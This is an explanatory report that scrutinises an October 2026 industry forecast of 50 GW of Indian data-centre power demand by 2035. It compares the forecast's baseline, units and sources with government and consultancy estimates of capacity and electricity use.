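# The forecast that Indian data centres will need 50 GW of power by 2035

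## What was forecast in October 2026, and by whom?

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data, run online services and, increasingly, train and run artificial intelligence (AI). They use electricity day and night to power the computers and keep them cool. India's industry grew up around Mumbai, Chennai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru and Delhi, and is now spreading elsewhere as states compete for investment, according to S&P Global's *How Indian states are reshaping the data center landscape* (2026).

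In mid-October 2026, Indian industry leaders forecast that the power demand of the country's data centres would grow from under 500 megawatts (MW) to nearly 20 gigawatts (GW) by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035. A gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. India's total power demand reached a record 270.8 GW on 21 May 2026, and 50 GW is a little under a fifth of that.

According to the forecast, the grid would need stronger transmission lines, which carry bulk power over long distances, and stronger distribution lines, which deliver it to customers. It would also need new high-voltage corridors, energy storage, and AI to help run the system.

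On these figures, demand would rise a hundredfold in about nine years. It would grow fortyfold by 2030, or about 150% a year, and then two and a half times by 2035, or about 20% a year. The increase in gigawatts would be steadier, at roughly 5 GW a year up to 2030 and 6 GW a year after that. The fortyfold rise depends heavily on the starting figure, which is probably too low. From a base of 1.5 GW, the number more often given, demand would grow about thirteenfold by 2030.

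### Where the figures come from

The only known record of the forecast is a short, machine-written news summary dated 16 October 2026. No transcript, recording or full article has been found. The venue, exact wording and method are therefore unknown, as is the meaning of "power demand".

The summary attributes the figures to "industry leaders" in general. The only person it names is Sandeep Zanzaria, who heads the grid-equipment company GE Vernova T&D India, and it credits him only with a remark about the need for consistent policy, not with the forecast.

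Zanzaria's earlier statements are mixed evidence on whether he contributed to the forecast. In May 2026, on GE Vernova T&D India's *Q4 FY25-'26 Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that India had about 1.4 or 1.5 GW of data centres installed, three times the forecast's starting figure. An analyst then suggested that data centres would remain a minor source of demand. She said projections ranged from 6 or 7 GW to 10 GW within five to seven years, and that a single large coal-fired project could supply most of that increase. Zanzaria replied that nobody in the United States had foreseen the boom there two years earlier, and that India might eventually add 4 to 5 GW a year.

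Four years at that pace, on top of 1.5 GW, gives 17.5 to 21.5 GW in 2030, very close to "nearly 20". The match may be chance. He said "maybe", gave no start date, and argued from the American example without listing any Indian projects. Still, equipment sellers were using numbers of this size five months before the forecast. In August, on GE Vernova T&D India's *Quarter 1 Financial Year 2026-'27* (2026) call, he instead cited government estimates that AI, data centres and electric vehicles would together add around 30 GW to India's peak demand over five to six years.

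### What Zanzaria's company sells

GE Vernova T&D India is the publicly traded Indian transmission business of the American company GE Vernova. Power Line's *Interview with Sandeep Zanzaria* (2025) lists its core hardware: transformers, which change voltage; reactors, which steady the voltage on long lines; and circuit breakers and other switchgear, which connect and cut off circuits. The company also sells GridOS, software that uses AI to help grid control rooms cope with variable supply, and builds high-voltage direct current (HVDC) links, which move large amounts of power over long distances with low losses. Its customers include POWERGRID, the central government's transmission company, which has ordered transformers and reactors from GE Vernova's factory in Vadodara for delivery in 2026 and 2027.

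The forecast's list of upgrades includes transmission equipment, high-voltage corridors and AI-assisted grid management, all of which this company makes. The list also includes distribution, but Zanzaria told investors in May that the company has no factories supplying transformers and similar products to that market. The company gains when planners expect steep growth and order early. It gains a little more from data centres, which Zanzaria says pay better prices for the same products.

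The forecast may still be right. Equipment makers often hear of large projects before anyone else, because developers come to them during design. Zanzaria has also been rather careful with investors, who would have welcomed optimism. As of May, data centres were a "very insignificant" part of the company's order backlog. In August he described a few product orders, with much larger sites on the drawing board, and would not promise that these would become contracts within the next two or three quarters. On the company's October call, quoted in Mint's *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India's data centre boom*, he still spoke of projects on the drawing board. At the end of June the company had orders worth ₹209 billion, more than three years of revenue, so its business does not depend on the forecast coming true.

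### New Delhi in the week of 12 October

At least three events in the capital that week covered the forecast's subject. There is no known account of the forecast being made at any of them, and it may just as well have come from interviews.

The closest fit by theme is the conclave "Making Indian Power Sector AI Enabled", which the Central Electricity Authority (CEA) held on 14 and 15 October. The CEA is the government body that forecasts electricity demand and plans power stations and transmission. Hindustan Times reported that its partners were the Central Board of Irrigation and Power and the business federation FICCI. The programme in Free Press Journal's *India's Power Sector Set For AI Push* (2026) included modernising transmission and distribution, grid stability, regulatory reform and AI in "green data centres". The ministers who addressed the conclave by video spoke mainly about using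 AI to predict demand and solar output, spot faults before they cause outages, and get more out of existing lines. Someone there also discussed how much data centre capacity India will have, because the CEA's chairperson, Ghanshyam Prasad, told a reporter on the sidelines that 24 to 26 GW was "what has been said today", according to The Tribune's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 24–26 GW*, and that figure is about half the forecast's for 2035.

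Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of Hitachi Energy, spoke to CNA at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum, a meeting of business and government leaders held from 13 to 15 October. His company competes with GE Vernova in grid equipment. In CNA's *AI boom puts growing strain on electricity grids, says Hitachi Energy CEO*, he recalled data centres of 20 to 30 MW and said the talk was now of 2 GW. He called inadequate grids the first obstacle to meeting new demand. In an interview the same month, Mint's *India a keystone for Hitachi Energy supply chain amid global power crunch*, he said a data centre takes one to three years to build, while the power stations and lines to serve it can take around ten.

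The equipment makers' best argument is that if power lines take longer to build than a data centre, somebody must rely on a forecast to commit to the lines before the customer exists. But Schierenbeck's ten-year figure includes planning and generation. For transmission alone, developers in India now get about 24 to 30 months, according to an analyst on GE Vernova T&D India's August call.

Policy Perspectives Foundation, a think tank, and Orange Circle Energy, a company, organised a smaller event, RE: DIALOGUES 2026, on 14 October. Their sponsored release, Business Standard's *Beyond Generation* (2026), lists the event's four themes as electricity demand, transmission and distribution, regulatory stability and the economics of generation. The theme of regulatory stability is similar to the remark credited to Zanzaria, but many people in Indian energy make that remark.

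### Who plans, carries and sells electricity

The central government and the states share responsibility for electricity in India. The Ministry of Power sets national policy, and the CEA makes plans that follow it, relying partly on information from the states. Singh's *India aims to more than double installed power capacity* reports that, at a conference in late November 2026, states agreed to submit their projections of demand growth and transmission needs within a month. Public and private companies own the power stations.

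Two layers of high-voltage network carry the power. The inter-state system connects the states, and each state also has its own network. POWERGRID owns most of the inter-state system and competes with private developers in auctions to build new lines. In Outlook Business' *International Pension Funds To Play Key Role In RE Sector's Next Phase*, the top official of the renewable energy ministry said the CEA is planning for another 400 GW of renewable power by 2035-36, with 250 GW using the inter-state system and the rest using the states' networks.

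The last link is the distribution company, the local utility that delivers electricity and sends the bill. State governments own most of these companies, and state regulators set their prices. Under a system called open access, a large customer can instead buy electricity directly from a generator and pay the utility for the use of its wires. Data centres use both routes. Andhra Pradesh has also decided to let the large data centre that the Adani Group is building there for Google's parent, Alphabet, have its own distribution licence.

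With so many authorities involved, asking for consistent policy is a substantive request. In *If India wants to fuel the AI boom*, the columnist Mukherjee describes a case from Maharashtra, the state around Mumbai. Solar producers there used to pay the state utility to store their daytime surplus so they could supply customers through the night. Early in 2025 the state regulator, at the utility's request, sharply cut this right. Mukherjee accepts the reasoning for new projects, since midday power is now abundant and storing it with the grid strains the grid. But he objects that the rule also applied to existing plants and, by his account, made 40% of their output useless. A data centre that had signed up for round-the-clock solar power on the old terms would have lost part of its supply because of the change.

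### Measuring the demand of a data centre

Power, measured in megawatts or gigawatts, is the rate at which a power station produces energy or a data centre uses it. The total energy over a year is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt running continuously for a year comes to 8.76 TWh, because a year has 8,760 hours.

India's installed generation capacity, the combined maximum output of all its power plants, was about 555 GW in October 2026. Its record peak demand, the most that customers have drawn at one time, is less than half of that. But India cannot use all of this capacity at once, because solar panels produce nothing after dark, wind varies, and other plants stop for repairs. The power secretary, Pankaj Agarwal, said that in October 2026 India had surplus power in the sunny hours but could barely meet evening demand on some days (Keshari, 2026, *Power sector needs ₹200 trillion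 investment by 2047*).

There are even more measures for a single data centre. The example here is a data centre with an IT capacity of 100 MW, meaning that its designers have allowed 100 MW for the computers alone. The International Energy Agency puts a conventional data centre at 10 to 25 MW and a very large AI one at 100 MW or more, according to Financial Express' *How India is facing 191 TWh electricity demand*. The other numbers below are round assumptions, chosen to show the steps.

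The computers rarely all run at full power, so suppose they draw 90 MW in their busiest hour and 70 MW on average. The site also needs electricity for cooling and to cover electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead by dividing the site's total electricity use by that of its computers alone. With a PUE of 1.4, the site draws 126 MW in its busiest hour (90 × 1.4) and 98 MW on average (70 × 1.4). Its load factor, which is average draw divided by highest draw, is 78%. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses about 0.86 TWh. Agarwal put India's electricity consumption per person at 1,488 kilowatt-hours a year for all uses, so this site would use as much as about 577,000 average Indians.

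The contracted load is the most power the operator is entitled to draw. The operator will want enough power for full halls on a very hot day and might sign for 150 MW. The grid has to be ready to deliver that amount even if the site never draws it.

The same building is thus a 98, 100, 126 or 150 MW data centre, depending on who is counting. For the forecast the difference is large. If every Indian data centre in 2035 resembled the example, "50 GW" could stand for any of the following:

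| If 50 GW means | Example site | Highest draw, all sites | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted load | 150 MW | 42 GW | 286 TWh |
| Highest draw | 126 MW | 50 GW | 341 TWh |
| IT capacity | 100 MW | 63 GW | 429 TWh |
| Average draw | 98 MW | 64 GW | 438 TWh |

The bottom row shows about 50% more energy than the top row, because 50 GW equals about 333 such sites if it means contracted load and about 510 if it means average draw. Real sites may also use much less of their capacity than the example does. The consultancy Deloitte expects Indian data centres to have 8 to 10 GW of capacity by 2030 and to consume 40 to 45 TWh, according to Financial Express' *India's data centre power demand to jump 6x by 2030*. That consumption is an average draw of 4.6 to 5.1 GW over a year, a little over half the capacity, perhaps because new halls take time to fill. At Deloitte's ratio of consumption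 to capacity, 50 GW of capacity would use 225 to 250 TWh a year.

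## How much power do Indian data centres use today?

Estimates of Indian data centre capacity range from 1.5 to 2.2 GW, and the centres probably draw about 1 GW on average. The forecast's starting figure of under 500 MW is too low for either capacity or average draw.

All of these numbers are estimates. In December 2025 Shripad Naik, a junior power minister, told Parliament that data centres were using about 1 GW. In the same reply the government acknowledged that it does not track their consumption centrally, according to KNN India's *Data Centres Consume 1 GW Power* (2025).

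### Capacity

Official figures from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) show capacity rising from 375 MW in 2020 to around 1,500 MW in 2025, as Rediff's *Data Centre Electricity Demand to Reach 13.56 GW by 2032* reported. Indian Infrastructure's *Government promotes sustainable growth of data centres* gives a later government figure of about 1,575 MW. The property consultancy Savills gets almost the same result by adding up cities. Its table in Express Computer's *India's Data Centre capacity additions more than doubled in 2025* gives 1,132 MW of IT capacity for 2024 and 1,520 MW for 2025.

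Several other estimates differ mainly because of their dates. Colliers, another property consultancy, counted 1,263 MW in April 2025, between Savills' two totals. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) gives about 1,900 MW for FY2026, which ended in March 2026. In mid-October the CEA's chairperson, Prasad, described the current level as "hardly less than 2 gigawatt". The news agency ANI took this to mean under 2 GW, according to Webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 24–26 GW* (2026).

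The highest estimate comes from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which puts capacity at 2.2 GW as early as 2025, including 275 MW for AI, according to Energetica India's *India Data Centre Capacity to Reach 12 GW by 2030* (2026). Differences in date cannot explain why this estimate is higher than the others, but Wood Mackenzie probably counts more kinds of building. Singh writes in *Hungry for power* that most large companies in India have their own data centres, and that leased ones have grown alongside them as firms move to cloud services.

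Singh's figure of about 1.6 GW seems to cover only leased space. He quotes the investment bank Jefferies, which values the leasing market at $1.7 billion a year, using an average rent of ₹7,400 per kilowatt per month. At that rent, $1.7 billion (roughly ₹150 billion) would pay for about 1.7 GW. Jefferies is therefore treating roughly the whole national total as leased, and any capacity that companies own and use themselves would be additional.

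The IT ministry's figures show capacity quadrupling in five years, or growing 32% a year. KPMG's figures show a similar rate, from 450 MW in FY2021 to 1,900 MW in FY2026, but the growth is less steady, with a jump from 900 to 1,500 MW in FY2025 alone. Savills recorded only 191 MW of new supply in calendar 2024, so part of that jump may come from a change in what KPMG counted.

Data traffic in India has risen about thirtyfold since 2016–17, according to Jefferies, as people took up cheap smartphones, streaming and digital payments. Rules that favour keeping Indians' data in the country added to demand for data centres. More recently, the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud and AI data centres, have made long-term commitments for capacity, though KPMG says they add it in phases.

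### Where the data centres are

Nearly half of the capacity is in one city. Savills' total for 2025 breaks down as follows:

| City | IT capacity, MW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 707 | 47% |
| Chennai | 243 | 16% |
| Delhi and surroundings | 191 | 13% |
| Pune | 178 | 12% |
| Bengaluru | 102 | 7% |
| Hyderabad | 58 | 4% |
| Kolkata | 31 | 2% |
| Elsewhere | 10 | 1% |

Mumbai and Pune are both in Maharashtra, and Chennai is the capital of Tamil Nadu, so these two states have about 74% of Savills' total. Wood Mackenzie estimates their share at around 65%. Savills may be missing data centres in other states that companies own and use themselves. Its figure for Hyderabad looks small for a city where Amazon is investing heavily in cloud centres.

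Mumbai's data centres are also larger on average than those elsewhere in India. The Straits Times' *India's data centre boom is straining its power grid* counts around 270 data centres in India, 61 of them in Mumbai. Dividing Savills' capacity figures by these counts gives an average of about 12 MW per site in Mumbai and 4 MW elsewhere. These averages are rough because the two sources may not cover the same sites.

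The power engineers Pareek and Soonee point out in *Powering the AI Era* that operators cluster near internet exchanges and the main fibre-optic routes. The coastal cities also have landing points for undersea cables. Newer locations include Jamnagar in Gujarat, and the government lists Andhra Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Chhattisgarh and West Bengal as emerging destinations.

### Electricity consumption

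Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy institute NITI Aayog, said in October 2026 that data centres use about 0.5% of India's electricity, Mint reported. National consumption was 1,540.6 TWh in 2023-24, the year for which Naik gave Parliament a breakdown. Half a per cent of that is 7.7 TWh, or an average draw of 0.88 GW over the year. The Straits Times applies the same percentage to the electricity India generates, about 1,900 TWh, which gives an average of 1.08 GW.

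Other official figures are slightly higher. The top civil servant at the IT ministry told a parliamentary committee that data centres were using about 1,020 MW, according to ThePrint's *India data centres consume Himachal-sized chunk of power, set to match Jharkhand* (2026). That is nearly four-fifths of the average power draw of Himachal Pradesh, a state of 7.5 million people. Parliament's Standing Committee on Energy put the load at about 1.2 GW in its *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), without naming a source.

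Consultants generally start with annual energy use. Wood Mackenzie estimates 10 TWh for 2025 and S&P Global 13 TWh for 2024, while Deloitte estimates 10 to 15 TWh for 2024, according to Financial Express. The table shows all of these estimates in comparable terms.

| Estimate | Average draw | Energy in a year | Share of 1,540 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast's starting figure | under 0.5 GW | under 4.4 TWh | under 0.3% |
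| NITI Aayog, 2026 | 0.88 GW | 7.7 TWh | 0.5% |
| Power ministry, 2025 | 1.0 GW | 8.8 TWh | 0.57% |
| IT ministry, 2026 | 1.02 GW | 8.9 TWh | 0.58% |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2025 | 1.14 GW | 10 TWh | 0.65% |
| Energy committee, 2026 | 1.2 GW | 10.5 TWh | 0.68% |
| S&P Global, 2024 | 1.48 GW | 13 TWh | 0.84% |
| Deloitte, 2024 | 1.14–1.71 GW | 10–15 TWh | 0.65–0.97% |

The conversion assumes that officials who gave figures in megawatts or gigawatts meant average power over the year. If they meant peak power, the energy used would be lower.

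S&P Global's figure of 13 TWh is hard to reconcile with the data centre capacity that existed in 2024. It implies an average draw of 1,480 MW, of which 1,060 MW would go to the computers at the PUE of 1.4 used in the earlier example. By Savills' count, IT capacity grew from about 940 MW to 1,132 MW that year, averaging roughly 1,040 MW. Even if every data centre had run at full capacity from the day it opened, its computers would have used slightly less power than S&P Global's figure implies.

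Less efficient cooling would make the number easier to reach. A server that uses 100 units of power may need another 80 for cooling, according to Outlook Business' *Will AI and Cloud Growth Push India's Data Centres to the Edge*. That implies a PUE of at least 1.8. At that PUE, the computers would have drawn 0.82 GW, or 79% of capacity, which is still high for an industry that keeps opening new halls.

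Companies' own server rooms could account for the rest. If the halls on Savills' list ran like the earlier example, with computers averaging 70% of capacity and a PUE of 1.4, they would have used about 8.9 TWh. The remaining 4.1 TWh is an average draw of 0.47 GW, or about 9,400 server rooms at 50 kW each. That many is quite possible in a country with as many banks, telecoms companies and government offices as India.

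But Wood Mackenzie, which counts capacity most broadly, estimates only 10 TWh, and for a later year. If its 2.2 GW of capacity already includes companies' own facilities, S&P Global's figure is probably too high. An average draw of 1 to 1.2 GW fits most of the evidence.

### How much of their capacity do they use?

Metered data from the largest clusters would resolve much of the uncertainty about current use, but no distribution company in Mumbai, Chennai or elsewhere appears to publish how much power data centres draw compared with their contracted load. Pareek and Soonee say data centre operators rarely share real-time figures, for commercial and security reasons. Soonee, the first chief executive of the national grid operator, is well placed to know what its control rooms can see.

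According to official figures, Indian data centres draw 1,020 MW and have 1,500 MW of IT capacity. The draw equals 68% of that capacity, but part of the power goes to cooling. At a PUE of 1.4, the computers would use roughly 729 MW on average, a little under half of what the buildings can support. If operators had contracted 150 MW for every 100 MW of IT capacity, as in the earlier example, their contracted load would be 2.25 GW and they would be drawing about 45% of it.

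Wood Mackenzie's figures also suggest that Indian data centres use about half their capacity, since 10 TWh a year is 52% of what 2.2 GW would consume running continuously. Empty buildings are probably not the main reason, because Savills reports that tenants took up 427 MW in 2025, more than the 387 MW that opened. Leased halls can sit partly unused while customers install their servers, since the operator supplies only the building, power and cooling.

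### What could "under 500 MW" mean?

The figure could be the power that data centres draw rather than their capacity. That is the natural reading of "power demand", but every other estimate of the draw is at least three-quarters higher, and most are more than double. The computers would also have to be running at less than a quarter of the 1,500 MW of installed IT capacity. Nobody has metered the whole industry, so the other estimates could all be too high, but they would have to be very wrong for this reading to be right.

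AI data centres alone are a better numerical match. Wood Mackenzie's figure of 275 MW for 2025 would reach roughly 450 MW by October 2026 if it grew steadily at the rate the firm projects up to 2030. People also confuse the two categories. The Indian Express' *AI data centres to add 26.3 GW load by 2031-32* reported that in July 2026 the power ministry attributed its whole projected increase to AI data centres, but the newspaper compared this with an earlier projection that covered all data centres. But the October forecast, as summarised, is for data centres in general. If its starting figure covered only AI sites and its final figure covered all sites, much of the fortyfold rise would come from the change of category.

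The claim of "under 500 MW" most likely came from an out-of-date figure. It was correct in 2020, when the IT ministry put the total at 375 MW, and in March 2021, when KPMG put it at 450 MW. Ministers and newspapers constantly repeat the rise from 375 to 1,500 MW, and a speaker, or the program that wrote the summary, could easily have kept the first number and dropped its date. People in the industry, including Zanzaria, certainly knew that the current figure was higher.

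### How the starting point changes the forecast

From 2 GW, the rise to 2030 would be tenfold instead of fortyfold. The growth rates below assume four years to reach 20 GW.

| Starting point | Rise to 20 GW in 2030 | Growth per year to 2030 | Rise to 50 GW in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GW, as in the forecast | 40-fold | 150% | 100-fold |
| 1 GW, about the present average draw | 20-fold | 111% | 50-fold |
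| 1.5 GW, official capacity in 2025 | 13-fold | 91% | 33-fold |
| 2 GW, roughly the CEA's figure for capacity | 10-fold | 78% | 25-fold |

Each row is a fair comparison only if the 20 and 50 GW figures measure the same thing as the starting figure. Comparing 1 GW of average draw with 20 GW of capacity overstates the growth, because capacity is always higher than average draw.

The choice of starting point hardly changes the amount left to build. Reaching 20 GW by 2030 would take another 19.5 GW from the lowest starting point and 18 GW from the highest, while the industry added about 0.4 GW in 2025. Even from the highest, 2 GW, growth at the recent pace of about a third a year would bring the total to only a little over 6 GW by 2030. To reach 20 GW, the annual growth rate would have to more than double and stay there for four years.

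## How does 50 GW compare with other forecasts?

The forecast of nearly 20 GW by 2030 is close to what the Indian government now expects and well above what consultants expect. The forecast of 50 GW by 2035 is far above both. The highest official estimate reported for any year is 35.7 GW, for 2040.

Forecasters use different units and target years, so the raw figures are hard to compare. The table below includes two forecasters not mentioned earlier. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research business, expects Indian data centres to use 91 TWh in 2035, up from 11 TWh in 2025, according to Energetica India's *India's Data Centre Capacity Quadruples to 1.7 GW* (2026). The accounting and consulting firm PwC expects installed capacity of nearly 14 GW by 2035, according to Lokmat Times' *India's data centre capacity to see 20-24 pc growth* (December 2025).

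| Forecaster | Date | Target year | Figure | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed industry leaders | October 2026 | 2030 and 2035 | nearly 20 GW, then 50 GW | "Power demand" | Unknown |
| Power ministry | February 2025 | FY2032 | 5.64 GW | Demand from upcoming data centres | Sum of 22 projects |
| Power ministry | December 2025, again in March 2026 | FY2032 | 13.56 GW | Demand from all data centres | Not published |
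| Power ministry | July 2026 | FY2032 | 26.3 GW | Added load from AI data centres | Sum of proposals sent to states |
| Power ministry and CEA, internal | July 2026 | 2040 | 35.7 GW | Demand from data centres | Not published |
| CEA chairperson | October 2026 | None given | 24–26 GW | Capacity | Figure from that day's discussion |
| NITI Aayog member | October 2026 | About 2036 | 1–2% | Share of India's electricity | Not given |
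| Wood Mackenzie | July 2026 | 2030 and 2040 | 12 GW, then 191 TWh | Operating capacity, then energy | Own model, unpublished |
| Deloitte | By April 2026 | 2030 | 8–10 GW | Capacity | Not given |
| S&P Global | September 2025 | 2030 | 57 TWh | Energy | Projects and announcements |
| KPMG | July 2026 | FY2031 | about 6.4 GW | Capacity | Present capacity plus pipeline |
| PwC | December 2025 | 2035 | nearly 14 GW | Installed capacity | Investment commitments and policy |
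| BloombergNEF | August 2026 | 2035 | 91 TWh | Energy | Seems to build on a count of projects by stage |

### How the official estimate doubled

In February 2025 the Ministry of Power expected upcoming data centres to need 5.64 GW by March 2032. That figure is the sum of the power requirements of 22 projects, listed with their locations and expected years in an annex to the ministry's reply to Parliament, *Regarding the power demand of operational and upcoming data centres in India* (2025). Seventeen of the projects are in Chennai, and a 1.5 GW project at Shadnagar in Telangana makes up more than a quarter of the total. The ministry counted every project in full, without allowing for the chance that some would be delayed, scaled down or cancelled.

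By the end of 2025 the official estimate was 13.56 GW. KNN India reported it on 15 December, but newspapers usually call it the March 2026 estimate because a minister gave it to Parliament that month. On 27 July 2026, Naik told Parliament to expect "an additional load of 26.3 GW" from AI data centres by 2031-32, according to ANI's *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead* (2026). The official estimate had nearly doubled in seven months and grown almost fivefold in seventeen months.

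Ministry officials told The Indian Express that they built the new estimate from projects that states had received, so it is again a sum of proposals. This time there is no list of them, and BTW Media points out that the government has not published a breakdown by state or disclosed how many of the projects have secured a grid connection.

One state's plans can greatly change such a total. The February 2025 list had only 200 MW in Andhra Pradesh. In April 2026, an executive whose company works on the Google project there described the state's plan for 5 GW by 2030 in ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts, central electricity body warns states* (2026). That is nearly as much as the ministry had expected for the whole country fourteen months earlier.

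Naik's wording leaves some doubt about what the 26.3 GW is additional to, but it probably includes the 13.56 GW. If it came on top of that, the total would be about 40 GW by March 2032, and the October forecast would look modest. *Preparing India's power grid for the data centre demand surge* (Kumar, 2026) cites internal estimates from the power ministry and the CEA of about 26 GW by 2032 and 35.7 GW by 2040 for all data centres. This account is second-hand, but Kumar runs the distribution company in Chandigarh. The CEA chairperson's 24 to 26 GW also fits a total of about 26 GW. The ministry probably used "AI data centres" loosely, to mean all the large new sites.

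The estimate is hard to reconcile with the government's figure of 30 GW for AI, data centres and electric vehicles together, which Zanzaria cited to investors. The power minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, gave that figure at the India Electricity Summit, according to Construction World's *AI and Data Centres Could Raise India's Peak Power Demand*. If data centres add 26.3 GW, less than 4 GW is left for electric vehicles. The IT ministry seems to have been working with much lower numbers. ThePrint's report on the ministry's evidence to a parliamentary committee gave a projection of 4 to 5 GW within four to five years.

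#### Where the official path would be in 2030 and 2035

The power ministry's estimate is for FY2032, so comparing it with the October forecast requires working out what it implies for 2030. If demand rises by the same amount each year, from 2 GW in October 2026 to 26.3 GW in March 2032, it reaches about 21 GW at the end of 2030. If it grows by the same percentage each year, which is more usual for a young industry, it reaches only about 15 GW. The October forecast of "nearly 20" GW is therefore near the top of the range implied by the ministry's estimate.

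The gap is much wider for 2035. A straight line between 26.3 GW in 2032 and 35.7 GW in 2040 gives about 31 GW, and the October forecast is about 60% higher.

But the official figure for 2040 is probably the weaker of the two. It implies that demand will grow about 60% a year until 2032 and only 4% a year after that. The estimate it replaced also slowed sharply. That estimate came from the CEA's March 2026 adequacy plan, which sets out the generation India will need, and it put data centre demand at 13.6 GW by 2032 and just 16.4 GW by 2040, ThePrint reported. Growth may slow after 2032 simply because the forecasts add up proposed projects, and few developers ask for power ten years ahead.

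The official estimate has only gone up, which also supports the October forecast. One more doubling would take the estimate for 2032 past 50 GW, three years before 2035. However, the estimate is a sum of proposals, so it rises whenever companies announce projects, whether or not they build them. While it grew fivefold, the industry opened about 0.4 GW of new capacity a year.

### Why the consultants' numbers are lower

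Some consultants count only projects that have reached a certain stage. BloombergNEF counts 6.2 GW of IT capacity: 1.7 GW in operation, 1.3 GW under construction, and 3.2 GW with the land, power and permits needed to start. KPMG adds a pipeline of about 4.5 GW over five years to the present 1.9 GW, for a total of about 6.4 GW. Kang and Chauhan, writing for S&P Global, started from 1.4 GW in mid-2025 and expected more than 5 GW extra by 2030, for a total of more than 6.4 GW.

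The three firms must be tracking many of the same projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, 20 GW is about three times the capacity they can find.

This kind of count misses projects that do not exist yet. A company could choose a site in 2028 and still open a data centre there in 2030. The count therefore gives a cautious estimate for 2030 but is almost no use for 2035, when most of the data centres that open will be ones nobody has applied to build yet. It can also be too high if projects with permits run late.

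Wood Mackenzie forecasts 12 GW and Deloitte 8 to 10 GW, both more than the firm projects would provide. Wood Mackenzie's forecast is more useful here because it separates AI from other capacity. AI capacity rises from 275 MW in 2025 to 6,546 MW in 2030, nearly two-thirds of the total growth. Other capacity grows by about 23% a year, which is slower than the industry's recent growth. The disagreement between forecasts is therefore mainly about AI. If ordinary data centres reached 5.5 GW in 2030, as Wood Mackenzie expects, a total of 20 GW would require 14.5 GW of AI capacity, more than fifty times the 2025 level.

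#### Starting from the demand for computing

A forecaster can also start from the demand for computing. This means estimating how much people and companies will use AI and other online services, converting that into a number of processors, multiplying by the power each one draws, and adding cooling and losses. In principle this is the best method for 2035 because it does not depend on anyone having filed an application, but each step adds an assumption, and an error in any of them carries through to the final forecast.

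The central government's IndiaAI Mission has awarded contracts for about 34,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work. Kang and Chauhan estimate that these will use about 2 TWh a year, which is 6.6 kW for each chip running continuously. A high-end AI chip of recent years draws about 0.7 kW, or perhaps 2 kW including its share of the server and cooling. At 2 kW each, the 34,000 chips would use 0.6 TWh a year. The national forecast hardly depends on this programme, but any forecast of this type multiplies a number of chips by the power each one uses, with the same room for error.

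None of the consultants' public summaries gives enough detail to check such a calculation for India as a whole. BloombergNEF and Wood Mackenzie sell their full reports to clients.

#### PwC's growth rate, and one higher forecast

PwC's estimate of 14 GW is closer to an extrapolation. According to w.media's *India's total data center capacity to reach 14 GW by 2035* (2026), PwC based it on investment commitments by large companies and on favourable policy, and expects capacity to grow by 20 to 24% a year from 1.5 GW. Over ten years those rates give 9 to 13 GW, slightly less than the 14 GW estimate. PwC's forecast is the oldest of those for 2035, and predates the July revision by seven months.

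At least one forecast for 2030 is higher than the October one. India Capital Management, an investment firm, expects India's annual electricity demand to rise by 817 TWh between 2025 and 2030, and about a fifth of the increase to come from AI and data centres, according to Outlook Business' *Rising AI, Data Centres to Accelerate Power Demand in India, Says Report*. That fifth is about 163 TWh, roughly a third more than 20 GW of data centres would probably use. But the firm's total looks too high, because the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects India's total demand to rise by only a little over 570 TWh in five years, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

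### The forecasts on one scale

The table below converts between gigawatts and terawatt-hours using an assumed load factor (average draw divided by highest draw) of 70%, so one gigawatt uses 6.13 TWh a year (8.76 × 0.7).

This is a reasonable middle value, close to the 68% of IT capacity that Indian data centres draw today, according to official figures. BloombergNEF expects data-centre utilisation to rise from 59% to 69% over ten years, according to Inshorts' *AI use to push data-centre power demand to 300% by 2035*, though those figures are not specific to India. For 50 GW, a ratio of 59% would give 258 TWh a year, compared with 341 TWh at the example site's 78%. Several of these forecasts are for IT capacity rather than peak draw, but the error from treating them alike is small compared with the differences between forecasters.

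| Forecast | Year | GW | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Around 2030** | | | |
| Power ministry, July 2026 | FY2032 | 26.3 | 161 |
| October forecast | 2030 | 20 | 123 |
| Power ministry, March 2026 | FY2032 | 13.6 | 83 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2030 | 12 | 74 |
| Deloitte | 2030 | 8–10 | 49–61 |
| S&P Global | 2030 | 9.3 | 57 |
| KPMG | FY2031 | 6.4 | 39 |
| **2035 and later** | | | |
| October forecast | 2035 | 50 | 307 |
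| Power ministry and CEA, internal | 2040 | 35.7 | 219 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 2040 | 31 | 191 |
| BloombergNEF | 2035 | 15 | 91 |
| PwC | 2035 | 14 | 86 |
| NITI Aayog member | About 2036 | 5–11 | 34–67 |

A widely used figure for Deloitte's row needs correcting. Financial Express reported that data centres would consume 40 to 45 TWh in 2030, but Deloitte's *Powering Asia Pacific's data centre boom* describes this as an "additional" 40 to 45 TWh. Deloitte's wording fits its estimate that data centres will account for 2.5 to 3% of national demand in 2030. If 40 to 45 TWh were their total consumption, India would then be using 1,500 to 1,600 TWh, about what it used in 2023-24. Adding the 10 to 15 TWh that Deloitte gives for 2024 brings the data centre total to 50 to 60 TWh and national demand to about 2,000 TWh, which is much more plausible. It also means that Deloitte's data centres run at about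 70% of capacity, rather than the little over half implied by the newspaper's figure.

Deloitte's and S&P Global's forecasts for 2030 are close, at 50 to 60 TWh. The October forecast is about twice as high as those two and 1.7 times as high as Wood Mackenzie's.

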